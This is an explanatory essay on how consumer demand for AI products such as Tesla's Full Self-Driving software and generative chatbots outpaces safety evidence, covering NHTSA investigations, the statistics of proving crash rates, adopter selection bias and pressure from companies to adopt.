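# When consumer demand drives adoption of AI faster than safety evidence

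## What does it mean for demand to run ahead of safety evidence?

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" (FSD) software steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches. Active subscriptions rose from 1.04 million to 1.74 million in the year to September 2026, according to *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants* (Lambert, 2026). During that year the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the software runs red lights and stepped up another into whether it fails to warn drivers when its cameras cannot see.

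Demand runs ahead of safety evidence when people take up a product in large numbers before anyone can show how often it causes harm compared with what they would have used instead. The product may turn out to be safer than what it replaces, but millions of people have chosen it before the evidence exists, and regulators then have to work around that choice. Among AI products, automated driving and consumer chatbots fit this description best. The American car is an older comparison. Federal regulators have worked on the gap between what car buyers want and what protects them since Congress passed a vehicle safety act in 1966.

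### Demand and adoption

Demand is what people would choose if they were offered a product at its price and could refuse it, while adoption is what they end up using. People usually infer demand from adoption using sales figures, which works well enough for many products but can be badly misleading for AI products.

DRCF's *Understanding Consumer Use of Generative AI* (2025) suggests that much AI use does not come from consumer demand. A contractor for the DRCF, a forum of four British regulators, surveyed 4,000 people online in January 2025. Of these, 35% had knowingly used generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request. Another 40% had used it without realising, mainly because a search engine had shown them AI-written results. This second group had neither asked for the technology nor turned it down. They tended to be older and were more often women, and because they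 did not know they were reading AI output, they had no reason to check it.

Tesla's count needs care for a different reason. Lambert points out that it includes everyone who bought FSD outright before Tesla ended one-off sales in February 2026, at prices that reached $15,000, for as long as the car stays active. Tesla does not say how many of the 1.74 million pay monthly. (Ten million subscriptions, on the same definition, is one of the milestones in the pay package of Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive.) Hundreds of thousands of these owners paid for a car that would drive itself unsupervised, which Tesla has yet to deliver, so the product they are using is not the one they wanted.

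Tesla also reports that more than 75% of its new cars in North America came with a subscription in the third quarter. That looks like a take rate, the share of buyers offered a feature who choose it, but Tesla has not defined the figure, and a subscription that starts on introductory terms when the owner collects the car is weaker evidence of demand than one the owner keeps paying for. Still, many drivers do want FSD. Tesla has sold it only by subscription since February, at $99 a month in the US, so nearly all of the 460,000 subscriptions it added between the end of March and the end of September should belong to people who signed up for a monthly plan.

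### Safety evidence and a seller's assurance

Safety evidence consists of the tests, trials, crash rates and incident records that show how often a product causes harm compared with what people would otherwise use. The comparison requires dividing the number of harms by a measure of exposure, such as miles driven or years of use, and calculating the same rate for the alternative. Public information about a new product often includes only the number of harms.

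The red-light investigation is a fair example. Its opening notice, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. An estimated 2.88 million cars have the software. The reports were enough for NHTSA to open an investigation, but they can't show whether FSD runs more red lights per mile than people do, because the notice includes neither miles driven nor comparable data on human drivers.

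The count is also uncertain. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) cites federal records that list FSD or Autopilot (Tesla's simpler driver assistance system) as engaged in all three crashes, but redactions leave the public little to judge them by. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that stood still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, for reasons that Tesla redacted. A system that was engaged was not necessarily at fault. In July 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, confirmed that a driver had overridden FSD in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

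A seller's assurance is a claim that a product is safe, or that a fault is fixed, which outsiders cannot check. Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that it had a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" that removes the trouble its cameras have with glare. Eleven months later, NHTSA wrote in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that it had no information on when the update went out or which cars had it. By Tesla's own analysis, an update to the system that detects poor camera vision might have made a difference in 3 of the 9 crashes NHTSA had identified. Tesla also described limits in its internal data and labelling that kept it from finding such crashes consistently, so NHTSA believes the total may be too low. Tesla may be sincere about the fix, but it could not supply a full count of the crashes, so nobody outside the company could work out a crash rate.

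Users' confidence is a poor substitute for safety evidence. In the British survey, most of the "Confident Embracers", an enthusiastic group making up 18% of the sample, largely or completely trusted AI output for personal use, and one in ten did nothing to verify it. The more sceptical "Cautious Adopters" reported harms at a similar rate, so their wariness had not protected them much. People at ease with the technology were also considerably more likely to expect that it is well regulated. Across all users, about a third had noticed problems such as wrong or missing information, and a tenth of those, or roughly one user in thirty, reported some resulting harm, such as fraud or a mistake at work. That figure is useful, but it relies on people's own reports, and there is no comparison group, such as people who used an ordinary web search.

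### When the evidence has to arrive

Governments differ in when they make a seller produce evidence, and one product can meet opposite rules on two sides of an ocean.

New medicines and airliners need safety evidence before they reach the public. A drug company runs clinical trials before a regulator lets it sell a drug, and an aircraft maker needs a certificate before its design carries passengers. European car law similarly requires type approval, meaning that an authority must approve a vehicle or feature before it goes on sale. Tesla therefore had to win approval for its FSD software in Europe country by country. According to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, a report on Tesla's results published by the Chinese news service Tencent, Croatia, Slovenia, Czechia and Slovakia approved the software in the third quarter of 2026. That brought it to nine EU countries, with more than 100,000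 users who had driven over 160 million kilometres since the first approval. Under type approval, someone other than the seller reviews the evidence before customers get the product, but the evidence doesn't have to be made public. Popa notes that the Dutch approval file for Tesla's system is sealed.

In the United States, a carmaker can start selling a vehicle without anyone's permission, because it certifies for itself that the vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. When a maker of tow-truck bodies wrote in 1971 about a missing approval for the position of some lamps, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) replied that it "does not 'approve' vehicles or equipment" and that conformance was the manufacturer's responsibility. NHTSA tests vehicles after they go on sale. According to its *OVSC Mission*, its compliance office has run a programme since 1968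 that each year buys randomly chosen vehicles from dealers and sends them to contractors for testing. The standards set only a minimum, and NHTSA (2020) holds that a manufacturer need not design its vehicle so that the agency's tests can be run on it.

That last position matters more than it once did. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, a driverless car, meaning one that drives itself within set limits with no human supervising from the driver's seat. It has no fixed steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had notified NHTSA that it certified the cars as meeting every applicable standard. The same day, NHTSA opened *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) to examine the data behind that certification, and in particular how far it depended on Tesla deciding that some standards do not apply to such a car. NHTSA and ABC News' *Feds launch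 probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026) both put the number of cars at about 1,000, though Tesla started with only a few. NHTSA sent 21 requests, and 苏 reports that Tesla asked for more time and got 30 days, to 30 October, which meant passengers could ride for eight weeks before the answers were due.

FSD, despite its name, is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human must supervise. Engineers class it as Level 2 automation, whereas the Cybercab would be Level 4. NHTSA stresses that the driver of a Level 2 car "remains fully responsible at all times". This makes FSD's safety harder to establish than a driverless car's, because the software and the supervising human have to be safe together. In the red-light case, NHTSA is therefore asking whether FSD makes unexpected moves with so little warning that the driver has no real chance to step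 in.

A car can meet every standard and still have a dangerous defect. The compliance office's 2013 list of standards covers brake hoses, windshield wipers, roof strength and much else, but not software that steers. So the agency examines FSD mostly through defect investigations, which look into products already on the road. An investigation starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which staff collect complaints and crash reports and question the maker. In the red-light case, NHTSA sent Tesla its questions in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, when the software was already in millions of cars. If the concern holds up, the inquiry becomes an engineering analysis, which NHTSA must complete before it can seek a recall, as KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains. The investigation into poor visibility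 took 17 months, from October 2024 to March 2026, to reach that stage. In a recall, NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026) requires the manufacturer to notify owners and dealers and to provide a remedy, which for software can be an update sent to the car.

Makers of most consumer software, including chatbots, also sell it first and fix it later, usually with no standard to certify it against.

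A mandate is a legal requirement that every product of a kind carry a feature or meet a standard, and it affects buyers as much as sellers. Federal standards put seat belts into new American cars from the late 1960s, but in 1981 only about 11% of people wore them. Use reached 68% by 1997, after states began passing laws in 1984 that required people to buckle up. NHTSA weighs costs against benefits before it mandates a device, so evidence comes before the rule, the rule comes before the sale, and public demand for the feature comes last, if at all.

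### Too little safety, too much convenience

Buyers may want too little of a safety feature, as with seat belts, or too much of a convenient feature whose risk is unknown, as with FSD.

A reasonable standard for judging whether people buy too little or too much of a product is the amount they would buy if they knew the risk and if the price reflected external harm, meaning harm to people other than the buyer and seller. External harm is easy to overlook when a product is popular, because sales figures do not include the people who suffer it. In six of the crash reports behind the red-light investigation, a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an intersection against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Four of those crashes injured someone, and the people in the other vehicles had no part in the decision to use FSD.

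When buyers want too little of a safety feature, the evidence for it may still be good. Their willingness to pay, the most they would give for the product or for a reduction in risk, is too low. A carmaker that expects no return on seat belts has little reason to fit them. In this case the regulator has proof of benefit but the public is indifferent, so a mandate is the obvious tool.

Regulators face a harder choice when a feature is convenient and its risk is unknown. People in the British survey valued generative AI for its speed, ease of use and availability, though 53% thought its risks and benefits were about equal. They see the convenience every day, but the risk shows up rarely, to someone else, or in a record the company has redacted. A mandate wouldn't help because nobody has yet proved what the law should require, and a ban based on a few dozen reports would take away something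 people use and like.

The history of American car safety is mostly one of weak demand for protection, while demand for AI has so far mostly been strong demand for convenience. The two overlap, since cars themselves spread as a convenience long before Washington set any standards for them, and some automated features, such as emergency braking, exist for safety. Still, the difference limits what seat belts can teach us about FSD or chatbots. Regulators already knew that seat belts worked and had to persuade the public to accept them. With AI products, the public needs no persuading, and regulators often have to act before there has been enough use to show whether the products are safe.

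## How long does it take to learn whether a product is safe?

The amount of use needed to learn whether a product is safe depends mostly on how rare the harm is. Americans drove about 84 million miles for every road death in 2024, based on the death rate in NHTSA (2026). Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would need more than 8,000 years to cover that distance, so neither one owner's experience nor a year of tests on a small fleet can show whether a new driving system kills more people than ordinary driving.

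### What a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. That record limits how dangerous the fleet can plausibly be, but the true death rate need not be zero, because a fairly dangerous fleet can go n miles without a death by chance.

If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − r, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is very small. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would produce no deaths in n miles less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3. So with no deaths in n miles, the 95% upper limit on the death rate is about 3/n.

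In 2024, human drivers in the US had roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to travel about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. If one death occurred, they would need about 395 million miles.

A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 250 million miles, and would have none only 5% of the time. Even a fleet twice as safe would usually fail the test by having at least one death. The required distance also changes with the human death rate. NHTSA's estimate for 2025 is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which raises the distance to 273 million miles, and NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate for the first quarter of 2026 at 0.99.

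Drug-safety specialists call the 3/n formula the rule of three, and medical writers have discussed it since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Using the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they arrived at 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in the six years to 2015.

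Real fleets have deaths, and carmakers usually want to show that their systems are better than human drivers, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed in those cases. All their figures assume 95% confidence, and the last row also assumes an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
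| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distance in the bottom row is so large because chance can hide small differences. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would kill about 124 people, and cars that were 20% safer would kill about 99. Chance alone could move either count up or down by about ten, so a difference of 25 is just about large enough to trust. If the cars were only 5% safer, showing it would take 215 billion miles.

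Injuries and crashes accumulate much faster than deaths, but they may be a poor measure of how deadly a system is. A system could avoid many minor crashes and still be worse at handling the rare situations that kill people.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before sale. One objection is that their calculation assumes nothing is known about the car's safety before it starts driving. A researcher whose group revisited the problem argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on an engineering mailing list, that nobody would build a car without reasons to think it safe, and that it is more realistic to ask how much the miles add to those reasons. That seems right, but the researcher also says that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence was justified beforehand.

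### Miles are no longer the obstacle

Kalra and Paddock assumed a test fleet of 100 cars. Tesla's FSD had 1.74 million subscribers in September 2026, by the company's generous definition. If each subscriber drives 10,000 miles a year and uses FSD for half of them, the fleet covers 8.7 billion miles a year with the system on, or about 24 million a day. At that rate, it covers 250 million miles in about eleven days.

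Those assumptions are, if anything, cautious. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) put the fleet at roughly 29 million miles a day by late April, when Tesla had fewer than 1.5 million subscriptions. At that pace, the fleet would cover the required miles in about nine days. The 11 billion miles needed to prove a 20% improvement would take 13 to 16 months, compared with 500 years for the fleet of 100 cars.

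Nobody can use the simple no-deaths test on FSD because it has had fatal crashes, but people drive enough miles with it that the test isn't needed. At the human rate, about 104 people would die in a year of FSD miles, which is enough to measure the rate to within 20%. Outsiders don't have a reliable count of actual FSD deaths or a fair benchmark to compare it with.

### A fair comparison

The right comparison for FSD is the death rate that the same people would have had in the same cars, on the same roads, without it.

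Differences in road type are the easiest to see. Cars crash far less often per mile on highways than on city streets. In Tesla's *Article 39*, the evidence it assembled for approval in Europe, 63% of FSD miles in North America in 2025 were on highways, compared with 46% of miles in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The FSD figures cover only cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer. If, for illustration, crashes were three times as common per mile off the highway, FSD's mix of roads would give it a crash rate about a sixth lower even if the software made no difference.

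Tesla deals with this by comparing highways with highways and local streets with local streets. But it acknowledges that it can't also match trips by traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, all of which may influence when a driver turns FSD on. For example, if a driver takes the wheel whenever it snows, those miles count as manual driving. Tesla therefore describes its comparisons as observational associations rather than causal estimates.

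Cars differ too. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, according to Reuters, and newer cars of every make come with features such as automatic emergency braking. Comparing FSD with the average car therefore credits FSD with some of the safety benefit of those features. In Tesla's filing, the same FSD rate of major collisions on arterial roads, the main through roads below highways, is 90% below that of hand-driven Teslas without active safety features but 69% below that of hand-driven Teslas with them.

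Drivers who have a safety feature may also differ from those who don't. *Sample Selection in the Estimation of Air Bag and Seat Belt Effectiveness* (Levitt and Porter, 1999) compared people in fatal two-car crashes who had airbags with people who did not. Police were 19% less likely to report that the airbag group had been drinking, and the group was 13% less likely to be under 25. Anyone who simply compared death rates would have credited airbags with some of the effect of sobriety. People who pay for FSD probably differ from other Tesla owners too, though it isn't obvious in which direction, and outsiders don't have the data to check.

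Safety comparisons also depend on what counts as a crash. Tesla compared its own crashes in which an airbag went off with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away by truck, which include many milder ones, and claimed that its cars went ten times as far between crashes. When a former NHTSA statistician compared only airbag crashes for Reuters, the advantage fell to about three times, and he did not accept that figure as a measure of safety either, because of the other flaws in the comparison. Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on or had switched off within the previous five seconds, whereas NHTSA requires carmakers to report crashes up to 30 seconds after a driver assistance system switches off.

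For driverless cars the definitions are skewed the other way. NHTSA makes their operators report crashes far too minor for the police to hear about. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, judged that only 22% of 736 such crashes were likely to have met the police threshold, as the trade journal Carrier Management (2026) reports. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a study of automated driving systems, or ADS, found two subtler traps:

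- Severity measured by towing makes driverless cars look worse. In 791 crashes a truck towed only the automated car, against 159 in which one towed the other vehicle, because operators recover a car that cannot resume driving itself whatever the damage.
- Severity measured by injuries makes them look better. About half of the driverless cars that crashed had no passenger to injure, which accounts for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between their crashes and human ones.

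Few operators publish their mileage, so Jang compared the mix of crash types. This method needs no mileage data, but it cannot show whether the cars crash more or less often. IIHS could calculate rates for only one company, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi service. The rates in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* varied by city, from 76% below the human rate in Phoenix to 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small.

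FSD also keeps changing. Former Tesla workers told Reuters that each update improved some driving behaviours and worsened others. Updates also change where people use the system. The highway share of FSD miles fell from 68% in 2024 to 63% in 2025, which Tesla attributes to version 13 of the software. Miles driven on an old version are therefore only partly evidence about the current one. At the April pace, a version in use for three months would gather about 2.6 billion miles. At the human death rate, that would mean about 32 deaths, enough to estimate the rate only to within about 35%. Pooling several versions gives a more precise estimate, but requires assuming that the updates changed nothing important.

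Finally, FSD's crash rate leaves out the crashes that drivers prevent by stepping in. If drivers catch nine out of ten dangerous mistakes, the software alone would crash ten times as often. The rate could also rise without any change to the software if drivers come to trust it and pay less attention. So a good record under supervision is weak evidence that the software would be safe unsupervised.

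An experiment could remove many of these problems. Tesla already gives some owners free trials of FSD. If it picked those owners by lottery and compared all their crashes with those of owners who weren't picked, whether or not FSD was on, the drivers, cars, roads and weather would be roughly similar in the two groups. The groups would have to be large, since some owners would barely use the trial, and the result would apply only to supervised driving with that version of FSD.

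### When nobody agrees on what to count

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is harder to count than road deaths because it has no register and no agreed threshold. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot (one designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support) for three hours a day may be neglecting friends, or may not have any. Researchers have to choose a questionnaire and a cut-off score, and their choice affects how many users they count as dependent.

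The baseline for chatbots is just as unclear. The alternative to FSD is driving by hand, but the alternative to a chatbot could be a friend, a therapist, television or an evening alone. Lonely people may also be more likely to seek out a chatbot, so a survey showing that heavy users are lonelier can't establish whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

A randomised trial can show whether a chatbot changes people's scores on a questionnaire meant to measure harm. Researchers assign some people by chance to use the chatbot and others to go without, then compare the groups' average scores. If the groups are large enough, a difference is an effect of the chatbot. The finding is limited to that chatbot, the weeks of the trial and the kind of people who volunteer for trials, and it doesn't establish whether the score was a good measure of harm. Medical reviewers face the same difficulty.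 *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of treatments, says general quality-of-life scales are no substitute for a detailed look at particular side effects. When a trial reports no harm, the guide advises reviewers to ask how hard the researchers looked, how many people they studied and for how long.

If 1,000 people use a chatbot in a four-week trial and none comes to serious harm, the trial has covered about 77 user-years. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious harm is 3/77, or about 3,900 cases per 100,000 user-years. Lowering that limit to one case per 100,000 user-years would take 300,000 user-years without a case.

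A trial has to be much larger if the harm also happens to people who don't use chatbots, as a mental health crisis does. If 10 people in 100,000 would have a crisis each year without a chatbot, and using one raises that to 11, detecting the increase by Kalra and Paddock's standards of proof would take about 13 million user-years in each group. Nobody is going to run that trial, and the more popular chatbots become, the harder it will be to find people willing to go without one. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal from trials about common, moderate effects, but for rare and grave ones they have to rely on records of ordinary use, with all the problems of comparison that FSD has.

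### Exposure while the study runs

Suppose a product starts with 1 million users, the number doubles every year, and it takes 3.5 years for anyone to study a harm and act on it. By then the product has about 11 million users. That response would not be especially slow, since NHTSA took 17 months just to move its poor-visibility investigation from the first stage to the second.

The product starts with 1 million users and doubles them every year, so it has 2^t million users after t years. Over 3.5 years, that adds up to (2^3.5 − 1) / ln 2, or about 14.9 million user-years of exposure, compared with 3.5 million without growth. If the product causes one extra serious harm per 100,000 user-years, there would be about 149 extra cases, compared with 35 without growth.

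The final year accounts for 8.2 million user-years of exposure, more than half the total. Responding six months sooner would avoid about 48 cases in the growing population but only 5 in the stable one, so delay does more harm when people are rushing to buy a product.

Doubling every year is fast but plausible. Drivers covered 670 million miles with FSD in 2023, 2.25 billion in 2024 and 4.25 billion in 2025, according to figures from the Tesla watcher Sawyer Merritt that Teslarati (2026) published. FSD subscriptions grew more slowly, by 67% in the year to September 2026. If the number of users in the example grew at that rate instead of doubling each year, there would be 9.8 million user-years and about 98 cases.

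Growth produces evidence sooner. A million users accumulate the 300,000 user-years in the earlier example in under four months. But growth does little to speed up the rest of the work, such as setting up a fair comparison, following people long enough for slow harms to appear, or getting records from a reluctant company. The calculation also assumes a rate of harm, which nobody knows at the start. If the product instead prevents one serious harm per 100,000 user-years, the same 3.5 years of rapid growth spare about 149 people, and holding it back would have left most of them unprotected.

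## Who adopts first, and why before the evidence is in?

Some people adopt a new product within months of its launch, while others wait until nearly everyone they know has it. Early adopters provide the first safety evidence, but they differ from later ones, so their experience can be a poor guide to what happens when everyone else adopts it.

### The order in which people adopt

The sociologist Everett Rogers found that adoption dates for new ideas tend to form a bell curve, with a few people adopting very early, a few very late and most in between. He divided adopters into five groups by cutting the curve at the average date and at whole standard deviations from it (a standard deviation measures how spread out the dates are).

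| Group | Share of adopters | Rogers's description |
|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | Venturesome, with enough money to survive a bad choice |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | Respected locally, so others ask them before buying |
| Early majority | 34% | Deliberate, adopting just before the average person |
| Late majority | 34% | Sceptical, adopting once most others have |
| Laggards | 16% | Attached to the past and often short of money |

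The shares follow from the shape of the curve, so they are the same for tractors and chatbots. They exclude people who never adopt.

Rogers reviewed hundreds of studies and found that early adopters usually have more schooling, higher incomes and higher social status than later ones. They also follow the news and talk to experts more, know more about the product and cope better with uncertainty. Age is a poor predictor. About half of the 228 studies that looked at it found no relationship, and most of the rest found that early adopters were older. Wealth is probably both a cause and a result of adopting early, since rich people can afford to gamble on something new and get richer when the gamble succeeds.

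Much of this research was about farmers choosing seeds and equipment. A farmer who tried a bad seed mostly lost his own money, so his tolerance of risk may be a poor predictor of how readily people accept physical danger, especially danger they share with strangers.

Buyers who know more about a product may also lack evidence that it is safe. American hospitals, which had doctors on staff, owned 6 CAT scanners in 1973 and 1,471 in 1980. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that the machines had spread without formal proof that they were safe and effective. The hospitals were largely right about the scanner, whose inventors won a Nobel Prize, although experts later worried about repeated doses of radiation in small children.

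Which group a product has reached depends on who you count as a potential adopter. Tesla's 1.74 million FSD subscriptions equal about 17% of the 10.2 million vehicles the company says it has delivered. If you count every Tesla owner as an eventual subscriber, FSD has just reached the early majority. But even if all the subscribers were American, they would make up less than 1% of the country's drivers, so by that count FSD is still among the innovators. Generative AI is further along, since the 35% of people in the DRCF's British survey who had knowingly used it by January 2025 would already include much of the early majority.

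### What people pay for

Economists tried to measure demand for automated driving before anyone could buy a car that drove itself. Daziano, Sarrias and Leard (2017), in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay to Let Cars Drive for Them?*, estimated that many people would pay a significant amount for it. The purchase was hypothetical, however, and people can overstate what they would pay when they don't have to spend the money.

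Tesla owners have since had to pay for the company's driving system, FSD. Just before Tesla ended one-off sales, they could pay $8,000 once instead of a monthly fee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Driving System FSD Moving to Subscription-Only Model* (2026). Stumpf's *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD* reports that Tesla told investors monthly subscribers now make up more than half of the total. That means at least 870,000 people pay a combined total of more than $1 billion a year. The demand is therefore real, though it comes from one brand's customers and is for a system they have to supervise.

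The possible reduction in risk limits how much of that money could be for safety. At the 2024 rate of one death per 84 million miles, driving 10,000 miles a year carries a risk of death of about 1.2 in 10,000. If FSD halved that risk, a large benefit that nobody has demonstrated, the reduction would be about 0.6 in 10,000.

Economists price small reductions in the risk of death using the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, they spend $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value is $10 million. In *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life*, Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2012) inferred a median value of $7 million to $13 million, in 2010 dollars, from what car buyers paid for airbags. Prices have risen by roughly half since 2010, so at today's prices halving the risk would be worth about $630 to $1,160 a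 year to the median buyer.

FSD costs $1,188 a year, so even on a very favourable assumption about safety, the typical buyer would be paying slightly more than the lower risk of death is worth. This suggests that people are also paying for convenience. The convenience need not be worth much per hour, since someone who uses FSD for 5,000 miles a year at an average of 35 miles per hour has it on for about 143 hours and pays about $8 an hour.

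This is weak evidence, though. The calculation leaves out injuries, which are far more common than deaths. Subscribers are probably richer than the median car buyer and may pay more for safety, and someone who drives 20,000 miles a year would gain twice as much. Rohlfs and colleagues describe their own estimates as imprecise. Demand also depends on the reduction in risk that buyers believe in. Someone who believed Tesla's most flattering comparisons and expected a 90% cut could value it at $1,100 to $2,100 a year, and might subscribe for safety alone.

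### Why people don't wait

A buyer notices the benefit of a convenient product on the first day but may never notice the risk. If a new driving system doubled the risk of death, about 9,998 of every 10,000 people who used it for a year would still survive, and most would report only an easier commute. Rogers stressed that people judge new products largely by what friends and colleagues tell them. Word of mouth is a good way to learn that a product is pleasant, but it rarely reveals an uncommon danger.

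Trying a product is also the easiest way to learn what it is like, but even a careful shopper can finish a trial with no evidence about safety. Every new Tesla comes with a free month of FSD, and the popular chatbots have free versions. A month is long enough to find out whether the software brakes too sharply or a chatbot writes decent letters. But a driver who covers 10,000 miles a year and uses FSD for half of them will drive only about 400 miles with it in that month, far too few to judge the risk of a fatal crash.

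Waiting helps only if better information will become available, and the seller largely controls whether it does. Tesla has the crash reports and the mileage, and it redacts details from the public federal records. Someone who puts off subscribing for a year may learn little more. A sceptical buyer could treat the secrecy as bad news, but it isn't conclusive, because companies also keep records private for commercial reasons.

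Part of the harm falls on other people, and buyers have little reason to count it. Suppose a feature is worth $800 a year to its owner and causes $1,000 a year of expected harm, $400 of which falls on strangers. The owner weighs the $800 benefit against only their own $600 share of the harm and buys it, even though it does more harm than good. Lawsuits and insurance premiums can shift some of the strangers' share back to the owner, but only after a crash, and only if someone can establish who was at fault.

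The cost of finding out is another reason people adopt before the evidence is in. Safety information is a public good: one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and it is hard to keep from people who haven't paid. Suppose a trustworthy study of FSD would cost $20 million and the answer would be worth $25 to each of its 1.74 million subscribers. Together they would gain $43.5 million, but no single subscriber would spend $20 million for a $25 benefit. Each would do better to let somebody else pay and then read the result. A cautious person would likewise prefer that other people use the product first, but their experience helps only if someone collects and publishes it.

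Even if each buyer makes a reasonable decision with the information available, a product can end up with millions of users and no reliable crash rate.

### Why early users' records mislead

Airbags and antilock brakes show how early users can differ from everyone else. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (*An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, 2006) studied 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, when both devices were still spreading. They combined a survey with the state's accident records and jointly estimated who acquired the devices and who had accidents.

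Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have the devices. For example, married drivers and those with some college education were more likely to have airbags. The researchers found no sign that people with traffic violations, or young or poor drivers, were especially likely to choose the devices. This fits Levitt and Porter's finding that people with airbags were less likely to have been drinking.

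After accounting for which drivers chose the devices, Winston and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of either device on collisions or injuries. They inferred that drivers had responded to the added protection by driving faster or more aggressively, which economists call offsetting behaviour.

The inference is much shakier than the finding about who bought the devices. The researchers did not observe driving speeds, and their original sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. They estimated that airbags cut the chance of such an injury by 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points, so the data fit anything from a fall of about 70% to a rise of about 30%. The paper also gives NHTSA's engineering forecast for airbags in two versions, a 20% reduction in injuries in one place and as much as 40% in another. If the forecast was 20%, the estimate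 shows no offset.

Selection can mislead in either direction. A careful driver has fewer crashes for an airbag to soften, so the early record may understate how much the device would help a reckless one. With driver assistance, the early record may instead overstate safety, because the human is part of the safety system. Suppose that the first 16% of users catch 95 of every 100 dangerous mistakes the software makes, and everyone who joins later catches 90. The first group has 5 crashes per 100 mistakes, and later users have 10. Once everyone has joined, the average is 9.2, assuming they all use the software equally. The early record would have understated the eventual crash rate by nearly half, with no change in the software.

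It is unclear whether later FSD users are less careful. Winston and colleagues warned in 2006 that drivers might respond to systems for detecting and avoiding collisions by following other cars more closely, driving faster or paying less attention.

In the British survey, the keenest users of generative AI were also the most trusting, so a chatbot's early record could make it look more dangerous than it would be for the sceptics who adopt it later. A regulator who doesn't know who the early users are can't tell whether to expect the harm rate to rise or fall as a product spreads.

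### Do people want it, or do companies push it?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that, for much of AI, buyers don't get to choose whether to wait. Google shows an AI answer at the top of its search results, for example, and a company's helpline may connect callers to an AI agent. The institute attributes this to AI firms' need to earn back heavy spending on infrastructure, and describes a "deliberate push for AI everywhere", whether or not customers want it.

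Cloud companies rent out the computers that run AI, so they earn money from every chatbot reply, as the AI Now Institute (2025) explains. If computing power stays scarce, they profit from controlling it, and if models become more efficient, they can sell more of it at a lower price. Either way, they gain when people use more AI, which gives them a reason to promote it. Whether their promotion increases adoption is a separate question.

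Designers of large online platforms can push people to use AI. *Imposing AI* (2025) describes interfaces that promote AI features at the expense of existing features without AI, and misleading stories about what the technology is. A catalogue of such designs does not show how many people would have refused the features if asked. The British survey comes closer, because it found that more people had used generative AI without realising it than had used it knowingly. Critics who say that AI use is imposed have a strong case, at least for AI in search results.

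Tesla has also pushed its customers toward FSD. In January 2026 it removed Autosteer, which keeps the car centred in its lane, from new Model 3 and Model Y cars. Buyers who want lane-keeping now have to subscribe to FSD, while Toyota and Honda include lane-keeping in the much cheaper Corolla and Civic (Electrek, 2026). InsideEVs reported that FSD also came in a compulsory package on the Model S and Model X. Some subscribers may therefore have wanted only lane-keeping, and some buyers could not decline FSD.

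Those changes can't explain everything, because the share of new North American Teslas with FSD rose from 55% in the second quarter of 2026 to 75% in the third, months after Autosteer disappeared. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, says people are signing up even though they get the first month free. That is some evidence of demand, though Tesla hasn't disclosed how many later cancel.

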